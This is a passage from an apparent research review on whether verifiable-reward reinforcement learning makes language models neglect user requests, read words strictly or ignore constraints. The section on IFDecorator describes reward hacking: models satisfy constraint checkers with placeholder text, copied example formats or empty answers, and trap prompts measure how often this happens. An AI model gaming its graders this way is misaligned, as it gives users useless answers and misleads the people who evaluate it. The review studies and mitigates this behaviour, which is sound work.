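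Their remedy, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a range of likelihoods. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The method then calculates how likely each answer is given the request alone. The answer written under the constraints sets the lower bound, $\ell_0$, and the unconstrained one sets the upper bound, $\ell_1$. When $\ell_0 \le \ell_1$, an output with likelihood $\ell$ earns

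$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r_{\text{ver}} + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\text{ver}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

and an output within the range that meets no constraint gets no bonus. Below the range, the output resembles an answer to the request less than the original model's own constrained attempt did, so it keeps its ordinary reward but gets no bonus. Above the range, it is more predictable than a natural answer, which suggests repetition, and it loses everything.

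The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.1, but GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so even a small bonus can have a large effect. Suppose eight outputs all meet their single constraint and four fall within the range. Those four receive a reward of 1.1 and the others receive 1.0. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. When every output in a group passes the verifier, the bonus alone determines the advantages. This probably helps explain why bonuses from 0.001 to 1.0 all preserved quality.

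The results for the smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning show what each bound does:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) | Average log-probability per token | Answer length (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
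| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Across all five settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction to 34.64% and left quality at 4.59, slightly above where it started. It beat the original models in 40 of the 45 rubric comparisons. When a judge compared CALIF's answers with IF-RLVR's, CALIF won 78.1% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

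CALIF also serves as a control. The runs with CALIF and the runs with the verifier's reward alone started from the same checkpoint and used the same prompts, algorithm and training settings. Only the reward differed, and only the models trained on the verifier's reward alone lost quality across the board. So the reward caused the neglect, not further training on strange prompts. For behaviour (c), this confirms the hypothesis's first prediction, that a model is more literal after RLVR than before it, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters trained with rewards for meeting constraints.

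CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.66 points, less than half of IF-RLVR's 17.95-point gain. Perhaps much of IF-RLVR's gain came from the model no longer answering the request, which makes many constraints easy to meet. CALIF might also have withheld rewards from some good outputs whose likelihood fell outside the accepted range. Likelihood is only a proxy for quality, and it works only if the original model already answers the request reasonably well.

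### Adding a second grader

Other groups have tried to preserve the quality of answers by adding a model that evaluates them. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences. If an output received a positive reward from the verifier, they added 1 when the reward model scored it above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, close to the original 33.5, but the IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 with the verifier alone.

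*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model for a more specific check, called IntentCheck. This module removes the constraints from the instruction and has the judge decide whether the output does what the user wanted. The output earns a reward only if it passes this check and every constraint check, so an empty answer that meets the constraints earns nothing.

To see whether models were exploiting the constraint checks, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions that invite a known shortcut. One requires a blog title in double angle brackets and gives `<<title>>` as an example of the format. A model that copies the example passes a check for brackets without writing a title. Other traps test for dummy list entries, pointless repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of traps on which the output shows at least one of these patterns. They kept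 the traps out of the reward, so the model could not learn to avoid them specifically.

With IntentCheck, the reported hack rate fell from 14.53% to 7.60%. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B using scripts alone produced a rate of 65.74% at its worst. One model trained without IntentCheck was asked to name the basketball team that plays in Plymouth and include at least two placeholders in square brackets. It wrote a sentence full of placeholders such as "[author]" and "[city]" and never named the team. Training without IntentCheck also produced an IFEval score of 90.0%, higher than the 83.73% that Qwen2.5-7B reached with the full method, so choosing between the two by that score would have meant picking the worse model.

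The traps can only catch shortcuts someone has thought of, so a low hack rate doesn't guarantee good answers. The result still fits Byrnes's view that model judges can roughly follow a user's intention, since even a judge with 7 billion parameters greatly reduced the hacking. Noticing that a title is missing is presumably easier than counting the words in an essay.

### When constraint training carries over well

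Two groups found that training on constraints helped models with instructions quite unlike those in the training data. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used code to check hard constraints (length, format and keywords) and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge soft constraints such as style and content. The reward was the average of the two results. The training data had 22,000 English instructions, each calling for a single reply.

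This training started from Tülu 3 before its preference tuning and raised the model's IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5%. The model also improved at following system prompts (33.2% to 54.7%) and at following constraints through the third turn of multilingual conversations (40.3% to 54.0%). Its AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas the score of Pyatkin and colleagues' model had fallen.

The different starting points explain part of this contrast. Peng and colleagues used a model that had not yet learned from preferences and had a lot of room to improve, while Pyatkin and colleagues used one that had already gained most of what preference tuning offers. The rewards also differed, because Peng and colleagues combined code checks with a judge that read each answer to check its style and content. When they removed the judge and kept only the code, training lowered the model's score on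 CFBench, a broad test of constraints drawn from real use, from 63.0% to 59.0%. On this evidence, rewarding only what code can check made the model worse at following instructions generally.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same dataset. They trained four models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on hard constraints only, on soft constraints only and on the full mixture. Every model averaged higher across five tests after training on hard constraints than after training on soft ones. Qwen2.5-7B's average, for example, rose from 51.56 to 57.85 with hard constraints and to 55.18 with soft ones. Training on hard constraints even raised its CFBench score from 44% to 49%, although code can't check most of what that test measures.

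On average, hard constraints beat the mixture in two models and trailed it in the other two, always by less than 0.6 points. These results don't support Zeng and colleagues' claim that hard constraints also consistently beat the mixture. Hard constraints did about as well, though, with only 22.3% of the data.

They attribute this to the precision of the reward. Measured against human labels, the code detected 81.2% of the outputs that broke a hard constraint, while the judge model used in training, Qwen3-32B, detected only 20.9% of those that broke a soft one. They tested this explanation by training on hard constraints and randomly changing some rewards to full marks. Changing up to 10% of the rewards did not hurt performance, but performance fell as the errors became more common.

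Differences in the prompts likely help explain why code-only rewards helped in one study and hurt in another. Peng and colleagues' code-only run apparently left the soft constraints in the prompts but stopped grading them, so the model repeatedly saw instructions it could ignore without losing reward. Zeng and colleagues selected data with hard constraints, so the grade covered more of what the prompt asked. If this explanation is right, models learn to neglect instructions that are stated but ungraded, and training on hard constraints is not harmful in itself. Other explanations remain possible because the two groups also used different starting models, and Zeng and colleagues rewarded an output only if it met every constraint.

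When code checks only the hard constraints, nothing grades how well the model handles the rest of the request, so it is surprising that Zeng and colleagues' models did not do worse. The source of the constraints may matter. Peng and colleagues built the dataset by taking existing answers and writing constraints those answers already satisfied, so at least one sensible answer met each set. Pyatkin and colleagues attached constraints to requests at random and acknowledge that some may seem contrived. When a constraint fits the request, a model has less to gain by giving up a sensible answer to satisfy it. No group has trained the same model on both kinds of constraint and compared the results, though the experiment would be fairly cheap.

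Zeng and colleagues' results also conflict less with Yoon and colleagues' than the headlines suggest, because Zeng's five tests measure constraint satisfaction, not response quality. A model could improve on all five and still write thinner answers. Zeng's group also tested writing quality for a later method, which drops prompts that never earn a reward and allows at most one soft constraint per prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's writing score rose slightly, from 5.9 to 6.0. This is some evidence that constraint training need not harm answers, though the method did not rely on hard constraints alone.

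Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu model, which had already received the usual instruction training, lost 1.1 points on a mathematics test after IF-RLVR. Zeng and colleagues report that IF-RLVR reduced accuracy on the same test by 76.8 points, but that figure comes from comparing an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with one that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained from a raw base model, without the usual instruction training.

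### Released models and coding tests

The experiments so far involved small models trained by academic groups, except for the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, some of which have 32 billion parameters. The OLMo 3 family offers a comparison closer to a developer's real training. Yoon and colleagues used IFBench to test the family's three pairs of checkpoints from before and after RLVR. In every pair, the later checkpoint met more constraints but answered the requests less well. Its answers were also less likely given the request alone, as in the controlled experiments. But the RLVR stage mixed checkable constraints with other tasks, so these pairs can't show which part of the training made the answers worse.

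The leading commercial models show a similar pattern. Yoon and colleagues had three judge models rate the commercial models' answers and found that models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality answers. All of them answered well without a constraint, but adding one lowered quality most in the models that were best at meeting constraints, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gave the five-number answer described earlier. This matters to anyone choosing a model by its published scores, because Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation company, measures instruction-following only by constraint satisfaction on IFBench.

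IF-RLVR may not explain these commercial models' behaviour, even though some of their developers did use reinforcement learning for instruction-following. In an earlier comparison of four models by Pyatkin and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 had the constraint scores that agreed best with a judge's ratings of its answers, although its developers had used RLVR on checkable constraints. Evidently, some training of this kind doesn't have to ruin the answers, and the rest of a developer's training can make up for any harm.

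None of the controlled experiments used coding tests as a reward. Unlike constraint checks, coding tests at least partly check whether the model did what the user asked. If a user asks for a function and the model returns only the word "config", the tests fail and the model gets no reward. A model trained on code can still exploit gaps in the tests, but it usually can't ignore the task as easily as a model rewarded only for meeting constraints. The neglect that IF-RLVR causes is therefore weak evidence that training on coding tests alone would make a model neglect requests.

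## Experiments that train on mathematics and code, then test obedience to instructions

The hypothesis usually concerns models rewarded for correct answers or passing tests, not for meeting constraints. Several groups have trained models this way and then checked whether they still obey simple instructions, such as to answer in Chinese or avoid commas. These experiments measure constraint satisfaction, and the user states every constraint outright. When a model fails, it works on the request but neglects the constraint, which is the reverse of behaviour (c). Nearly all the training used mathematics, so there is much less evidence on code.

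### Obedience before and after mathematics training

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test built from 420 mathematics problems that range from primary-school exercises to problems from the American competition AIME. Each prompt includes one, two or three constraints from a set of 15, which cover length, wording, format, and how the answer begins or ends. One constraint requires the model to finish with "Any other questions?" and write nothing after it. A program checks the constraints and, separately, the final answer.

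Of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B followed instructions best, meeting every constraint on 50.71% of prompts. Model size did not reliably predict performance, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (44.05%) beat a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek (41.43%). The models differ in too many ways for these results to show how RLVR affected any of them.

Fu and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment with four Qwen2.5 models that had not had the usual instruction training. They trained one copy of each with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems. A second copy learned to imitate 18,000 long, correct solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and a third did the imitation first and GRPO afterwards. Converted from percentages, the number of MathIF prompts (out of 420) on which each copy met every constraint was:

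| Starting model | Before training | GRPO only | Imitation only | Imitation, then GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 40 | 33 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 44 | 33 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 35 | 33 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 33 | 34 | 36 |

GRPO lowered all four scores, and the paper concludes that training for reasoning makes models worse at following instructions. But three of the scores fell by eight prompts or fewer, which could easily be due to random sampling of the models' answers. Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly got worse, and imitation, which uses no verifier during training, hurt that model even more. Adding GRPO after imitation changed the scores by at most three prompts. If anything in these experiments harms instruction following, it seems to be learning to reason at length, regardless of the training method.

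The damage to Qwen2.5-7B was also easy to limit. When the group added a bonus of 0.1 for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer, after GRPO the model followed the instructions in 61 prompts instead of 44, though it improved less at mathematics.

A newer experiment found that mathematics training can improve obedience. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, again rewarding only correct final answers. They then sampled 32 outputs for each prompt in IFEval and IFBench, where the requests are mostly not mathematical. The changes, in percentage points, were:

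| Model and test | Average success rate | Prompts with at least one success in 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

The two columns can move in opposite directions because the models became more consistent. Before training, many prompts produced a mix of successes and failures. After training, more prompts produced only successes and more produced only failures.

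The first column shows that the trained models follow instructions slightly more often, which matters to someone who sends a prompt once. The second column matters more to a developer who wants to keep training, because GRPO provides no learning signal from a prompt on which every output fails. Wei and colleagues use the term "support reshaping" to describe how training against one verifier changes which successes a later verifier can find and reward.

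The rise in average obedience modestly supports the hypothesis, if literalness means meeting stated constraints. But the group did not rate how well the mathematics-trained models answered those requests, so the models may show the kind of neglect that Yoon and colleagues found after IF-RLVR. The models' starting point may also explain the rise. Both started without the usual instruction training, and a raw model that learns to produce clean, finished answers will probably meet more constraints by accident.

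### Does long reasoning cause the disobedience?

Fu and colleagues suspected that longer reasoning made models worse at following instructions. They trained four copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already reasoned at length, on the same problems with the same reward. Only the limit on output length during training differed, and outputs that exceeded it were cut off and earned no reward. The original model met every constraint on 72 of the 420 prompts. Training with a limit of about 1,000 tokens raised this to 80, while a limit of about 8,000 lowered it to 60. Limits in between gave 69 and 71. Accuracy in mathematics moved roughly the other way, falling from 36.13% to 28.73% with the shortest limit and rising to 39.82% with the longest.

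So training with the same verifier made the model more obedient in one run and less obedient in another, though the increase is small enough to be chance. These results don't fit the simple claim that rewarding correct answers reduces obedience.

They attribute this to the distance that long reasoning puts between the constraint and the answer, which makes the model lose track of what the user asked. To test this, they added the word "Wait" at the end of the reasoning and then repeated the constraint. Qwen3-32B's obedience rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

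Part of the apparent effect of length could come from the test itself, which stopped every output at 16,384 tokens. An output cut off at this limit can't end with a required phrase. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured output lengths for many models, including the small DeepSeek model used in the length experiment. That model's median output on AIME 2024 problems was 16,363 tokens. If its outputs on MathIF were similar, nearly half of its attempts at the hardest problems would have hit the limit. Training it to be brief would then raise its obedience score just by letting it finish. This can't explain every failure, because AIME supplies only 60 of the 420 problems, but comparing only finished outputs would be easy and more convincing.

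Asking a model to reason can make it less obedient to instructions, even without further training. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared models' direct answers with their answers after thinking step by step. With step-by-step thinking, IFEval scores fell for 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B had one of the largest falls, from 75.2% to 59.0%. Every model also did worse on ComplexBench, a harder test in which constraints depend on one another. As in Kou and colleagues' experiment with "some", the models were not trained between the two conditions, so RLVR cannot directly explain the difference.

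The losses were much smaller in models built to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained heavily with RLVR, scored 83.3%, against 85.2% for its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and their ComplexBench scores differed by 0.1 points. Li and colleagues note that such pairs can also differ in other parts of their training. Still, if RLVR badly damaged obedience, one would expect R1 to trail V3 by more than it does.

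To find out how reasoning interferes, the group measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The small models they examined usually gave less attention to the words of the constraint while writing an answer if they had reasoned first. On average, the drop was larger when reasoning caused a failure. This fits Fu's explanation that the model loses track of the constraint. But Li and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the length of the reasoning and obedience, which fits that explanation poorly. Their tasks needed much less reasoning than competition mathematics, and perhaps the effect appears only when the reasoning is very long.

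Some of their failures may also come from the grading. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an Italian haiku without commas, as the user had asked, but the output was marked as a failure because the model's reasoning contained commas. Few users who ask for a poem without commas would care whether the reasoning has them.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *RAIN-Merging* (2026), which proposes combining the parameters of a reasoning model and an instruction-trained model, still describes a tension between reasoning and strict obedience to instructions.

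But *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a model trained in successive stages, found that the model followed instructions more accurately in its thinking mode. The model's developers had rewarded it for meeting checkable constraints, and it scored 83.13% on IFBench. Long reasoning evidently doesn't have to make a model worse at following instructions when the training also rewards following them.

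### Instructions about the reasoning itself

If models neglect whatever isn't graded, they should be especially bad at following instructions about their reasoning, because the verifier checks only their final answers.

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each question came with one of six instructions, such as to use only capital letters, stay under a word limit or write in Hindi. The instruction applied either to the model's reasoning or to an explanation in its visible response. On average, the models obeyed 57.3% of the time in the response and 15.6% of the time in the reasoning. No model ever reasoned in JSON (a structured data format) or in capital letters when told to, but DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language.

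The models also obeyed less on the harder sets of questions, even after the group adjusted for the length of the reasoning. Telling a model that it had failed and letting it try again raised obedience by an average of 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%. Training GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples of reasoning that obeyed instructions raised its score from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%.

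Kwon and colleagues suggest that RLVR may be the cause, since developers use it at scale with little attention to the form of the reasoning. However, they did not compare models before and after RLVR, and one of their six models also failed even though it had learned to reason by imitation, with no RLVR stage of its own.

Wei and colleagues provide the missing comparison. Using separate, longer training runs of Qwen3-8B-Base, they ran both MathIF and this test of reasoning instructions, and counted how often a single output was both correct and obedient:

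| Test | Training | Correct (%) | Obedient (%) | Both (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathIF | None | 35.9 | 25.0 | 9.4 |
| MathIF | Mathematics | 47.2 | 25.3 | 11.8 |
| MathIF | IF-RLVR | 37.7 | 43.1 | 14.8 |
| ReasonIF | None | 46.7 | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| ReasonIF | Mathematics | 52.2 | 23.5 | 12.6 |
| ReasonIF | IF-RLVR | 43.8 | 39.1 | 17.1 |

Mathematics training left obedience almost unchanged on both tests. The model already ignored most instructions about its reasoning before RLVR, so RLVR did not cause the problem here.

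The last column bears on whether models trade correctness for obedience. If the two were unrelated, the share of outputs with both would be the product of their separate rates. For the mathematics-trained model on MathIF, that product is 11.9% and the measured share is 11.8%. The two figures are within 1.5 points of each other in all six rows, which fits poorly with a trade-off. Fu and colleagues inferred one partly because outputs that were both correct and obedient were rarer than outputs that were only one of the two. But that happens whenever a model achieves each less than half the time, even if the two are unrelated, and this was true of three of the four models they examined. Their better evidence is that adding constraints made most models worse at the mathematics. Qwen3-14B, for example, went from 71.43% correct to 64.29%.

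### The order of training

Developers usually use more than one kind of reward, so Wei and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and constraints in both orders, but neither order worked well.

The model got worse at mathematics when it was trained on constraints first. It began its outputs with "Answer" instead of phrases like "To solve", and it solved fewer AIME problems even with 32 attempts at each. Switching to mathematics training then improved results, but within 20 steps the share of prompts with both successes and failures fell from 33.6% to 1.6%, which left GRPO little to learn from.

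In the reverse order, with mathematics first, constraint training improved obedience but sharply reduced the mathematical performance the model had just gained. A strong KL penalty preserved most of that performance but gave the smallest gain in obedience.

Yet the constraint-trained models could still do mathematics. They solved more problems when the researchers forced them to begin with a step-by-step opening, with no change to their parameters, so much of the loss came from how they started their answers. RLVR can therefore replace a habit while leaving the underlying ability mostly intact, though nobody has shown that this happens to the habit of considering what a user meant.

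These were single runs on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and longer sequences of training can give better results. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on human preferences, then checkable constraints, then mathematics, competitive programming and finally software repair. They report that later stages rarely lowered scores gained in earlier ones. The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.2% on IFEval, against 85.0% for Qwen3-8B. The larger model scored 81.9%, below Qwen3-14B's 85.4%, but both Nemotron models beat their Qwen3 counterparts on IFBench.

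This is the most direct evidence about rewards from code. It suggests that such rewards need not undo the obedience a model learned in an earlier stage of training, but it can't show how they would affect a model that skipped that stage.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* moved constraint training to the start. Its developers had found that this training could make answers less appealing to people, and that later preference training hardly affected how well the model followed instructions. They therefore relied on the later stages to make the answers appealing again.

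### Weak baselines and memorized problems

Tu and colleagues argue that many reported effects of RLVR depend on how researchers measure them. Two common mistakes are giving the trained model more attempts per problem than the model it started from, and comparing scores produced with different prompts or settings. When they re-tested published models under uniform conditions, some results shrank considerably. Open-RS3, a small model, had a reported score of 46.70% on AIME 2024 but scored 30.94% in their re-test.

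Memorization is another problem. The group showed models the first 80% of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of mathematics problems, and had them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct final answer 58.0% of the time. It gave none on AIME 2025, which was too new to have been in its training data. A small Llama model scored 2.8% on MATH-500, so the missing text was not easy to guess.

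These objections weaken claims about mathematical ability more than claims about obedience. Wei's group gave every model the same 32 attempts, and Fu's group compared each model with its own starting point. But 90 of the MathIF problems come from MATH-500, and all the models in both training experiments come from the Qwen family. A model that has memorized a solution might reproduce it verbatim and ignore a request to write it in lowercase. Repeating the experiments with new problems and a different family of models would address this.

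Tu and colleagues also say that RLVR can erode obedience, but they rely on Fu's and Li's experiments for this and did not measure it themselves. They reply to critics who blame the training data for such side effects that the design of the reward also has effects. They concede that the side effects are not inevitable, and that training a model to imitate long reasoning produces similar ones. For example, in their own test on a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, while a version trained by imitation left 102 and one trained with reinforcement learning left 103. As in Fu's experiment, most of the change came with learning to reason, and the verifier added little.

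They recommend that anyone using RLVR either include obedience in the reward or test it separately. The Nemotron results support the first suggestion.

### Disobedient models are not necessarily interpretive

Even if a larger experiment established that mathematics training makes models ignore stated constraints, that would not refute the hypothesis. A model that answers a geometry problem in English when the user asked for Chinese has become less literal in a narrow sense, but not more interpretive. An interpretive reader departs from the words when the user's purpose gives a reason to, and nothing about a geometry problem suggests that someone who asked for Chinese wanted English.

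None of these studies measured how well models infer what a user wants but hasn't stated. Even ComplexBench, which also uses a model as a judge, scores only stated requirements. Accuracy in mathematics is also weak evidence of this ability, because a mathematics problem normally states what to find.

Repeating the constraint helped, which suggests that models often disobey because they lose track of it. If a model had deliberately set the constraint aside, a reminder would be less likely to change its response. This evidence isn't decisive, because the repetition may also have signalled that the constraint was important.

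Other failures look more like misjudged helpfulness. Li and colleagues found that reasoning often led models to add explanations or translations that broke a constraint, such as English text in an answer meant to be entirely in another language. The model may have guessed that the user would appreciate a translation. If so, it was interpreting the request, but badly, because the user had ruled out English.

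One failure depended on how the model interpreted the word "above". A user asked for a hotel advertisement without commas and told the model to begin by repeating "the exact entire request above". Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated only the text above that sentence. With reasoning, it also repeated the sentence itself, and failed because the sentence contained a comma. A constraint checker records this failure the same way as one caused by overlooking the ban on commas.

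A better experiment would use pairs of prompts. In the first, the user asks for a welcome email entirely in lowercase. In the second, the user also asks for the email to include a case-sensitive password with capital letters. A literal model would write everything in lowercase both times and send a password that doesn't work. An interpretive model would make an exception for the password, and a careless one would use capitals in both emails. Testing checkpoints from before and after mathematics training on these pairs would show which behavior the training produces.

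## Language tests of whether reasoning models read words literally

Linguists study how people interpret words by giving them sentences that have both a strict and an ordinary reading. Researchers now give similar sentences to language models. These tests mostly measure behaviour (b), reading words by their strict meaning, and one recent study also uses them to test whether RLVR causes this behaviour.

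### Two kinds of implicature

Linguists call the inference from "some" to "not all" a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale of strength. "Or" is likewise weaker than "and", so if a waiter says lunch comes with soup or salad, diners understand that they can't have both. Adjectives can work the same way, since calling a film "good" often suggests that it wasn't excellent.

The implicatures of "some" and "or" arise by default in most sentences, unless the context rules them out. Other implicatures depend on a particular context. For example, Barb's reply that she has to work means "no" only because Alan asked about the party.

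Theories of human understanding differ on how extra thought should affect these readings. One theory is that every implicature takes effort to work out. In some experiments, adults who object to "Some elephants are mammals" take longer to answer than those who accept it, and fewer adults object under time pressure. If reasoning gives a model more capacity for this effort, the model should choose the ordinary reading more often.

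A rival theory is that default implicatures arise automatically, and listeners cancel them when they conflict with the context or with a check of the literal truth. A model that uses its reasoning for such checks should read "some" more literally, as "some and possibly all". Reasoning should still help it understand replies like Barb's, which require inference.

### What more reasoning does to "some" and "or"

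Kou and colleagues tested these predictions on 40 open models and seven closed ones. In a typical item, the model was given "Some boys play" and "Not all boys play" and had to judge whether someone who says the first believes the second ("yes" on the ordinary reading, "no" on the strict one). Other items covered adjectives, figurative language and indirect answers to questions.

The group varied only how much each model reasoned. Qwen3 models answered with reasoning switched off, with a reasoning budget of 64 to 2,048 tokens, or with reasoning capped only at 8,192 tokens. For models whose reasoning could not be switched off, the group inserted an empty reasoning block or compared low and high effort settings. The main sets had only 26 to 33 items per word, so the group repeated many of the tests with 300.

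The table shows how full reasoning changed the results of six of the models, in percentage points. The first two columns cover the share of ordinary readings, and the last covers accuracy on indirect answers.

| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | +3.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | +26.0 |
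| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +10.0 |

With reasoning, 30 of the 40 open models gave "some", "or" or both their ordinary reading less often. Four moved the other way, and six showed no reliable shift. But models generally got better at implicatures that depend on context. Several of the gains in the last column could be due to chance, but Qwen3-8B also gained 10.7 points on figurative language and 17.5 points on a second set of indirect answers. None of the 14 models tested on the second set got significantly worse.

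The wording of the question affects these results. When the group reworded it so that "no" was the ordinary reading, reasoning made Qwen3-8B choose the ordinary reading 22.7 points more often, so part of the original effect was a drift towards answering "no". To avoid this problem, the group also asked whether the second sentence must be true, may be true or must be false if the first is true. In this format, 21 of 24 models still became stricter about at least one of the two words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less strict about "some" in the yes-or-no format and slightly stricter in the three-way format, so its results don't support either conclusion.

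A stricter reading can be more accurate. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced *ImplicatureX*, a dataset of 271 implicatures, each paired with a continuation that cancels it. For example, "indeed, all of them" cancels "not all". When Kou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on this dataset, reasoning reduced the share of scalar implicatures it recognized from 100% to 65.2%, but raised the share of cancellations it recognized from 46.4% to 94.2%. Its average accuracy across the two rose from 73.2% to 79.7%. Without reasoning, the model often still concluded "not all" after the speaker had taken it back.

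### How the reading changes during reasoning

To find out when the model's reading changes, the group cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at successive points and made it answer from what it had written so far. With no reasoning, it chose the ordinary reading of "some" 35.8% of the time. This share rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens and then fell to 1.1% by the end. In 67.4% of traces, the model gave the ordinary reading at some early cut and the strict one when it finished. In another 31.4%, it gave the strict reading at every cut. For Qwen3-32B, the share fell without rising first.

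One published fragment shows the model's reasoning about whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. The reasoning states that all elephants are mammals and that "some" means at least one. It concludes that the sentence is true but not very informative, and settles on "yes" before starting to reconsider. The logic is sound, but it addresses whether the sentence is true, while the question was about how people talk.

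The opening of the reasoning also affects how the models read "some". When the group began Qwen3-8B's reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, the model's rate of ordinary readings rose from 0.0% to 12.8% on the smaller set of items, compared with 29.5% with reasoning off. The same sentence raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 1.3% to 44.9%, above its 39.7% with reasoning off. A neutral sentence of the same length had much less effect on either model. The models can evidently still find the ordinary reading, but their usual way of reasoning makes them less likely to choose it.

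### Does RLVR install the strict reading?

Before their main runs, Kou and colleagues wrote down the hypothesis that the strict reading comes from RLVR, and they planned two tests of it. The first is whether the default reading, which a model chooses without reasoning, turns strict at the RLVR stage and becomes stricter as that stage continues. The second is whether reasoning before answering makes a checkpoint lose ordinary readings, with the loss first appearing or growing at the RLVR stage. If the hypothesis is right, both should happen.

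They also specified what would count against the hypothesis. It would be weakened if the strict reading appeared with supervised training, before RLVR, or if it showed a trend in no more than two of five runs that applied RLVR directly to a base model. It would also be weakened if models that learned to reason only by imitation showed the same penalty as models trained with reinforcement learning.

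For the default reading, the group compared checkpoints from three open model families. The figures are percentages of ordinary readings of "some":

| Model | Base | After supervised training | After preference tuning | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | 75.6 | 39.7 | 53.8 | 32.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 43.6 | 42.3 | 37.2 | 24.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | not listed | 46.2 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

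Two of the three model families became stricter during RLVR, the stage the hypothesis names. Kou and colleagues conclude that the strict default appears during supervised training on reasoning traces in OLMo 3 and during preference tuning in Tülu 3, and the share did fall most at those stages in those two models. But in OLMo 3, the only family with intermediate checkpoints, it fell by another 21.7 points during the final reinforcement learning stage, dropping steadily to 47.4% after 100 steps, 41.0% after 500 and 32.1% at the end. In OLMo 2, the share fell by 12.8 points during RLVR, more than during any other stage.

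The 12.8-point fall is limited evidence because it amounts to only three or four items. The ordinary reading of "or" fell much less at the same stages, by 6.1 points in OLMo 3 and 3.0 in OLMo 2. Accuracy on indirect answers hardly changed at the RLVR stage in any of the three families.

The runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to the OLMo 3 base model are a cleaner test, and they contradict the hypothesis. Ordinary readings of "some" rose from 75.6% to 78.2% after training on mathematics, to 89.7% after training on instruction-following and to 94.9% after training on a mixture. A growing tendency to answer "yes" could explain some of this rise, but none of these runs appears to shift the model toward the strict reading. The group's methods also mention a run on code, which would be especially relevant, but the results table omits it.

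Two models trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5-7B also kept their original reading of "some". But one, Open-Reasoner-Zero, became much stricter about adjectives, with ordinary readings falling from 32.9% to 7.1%. The other, SimpleRL-Zoo, barely changed on those items.

RLVR may strengthen habits that a model already has. Before its reinforcement learning began, OLMo 3 had learned from reasoning traces to read "some" strictly, and further training may have reinforced that habit. A base model without that habit would have nothing to reinforce. This would explain most of the OLMo 3 results, but nobody has tested it. One test would be to give the same RLVR to two copies of a model that differ only in how they learned to reason.

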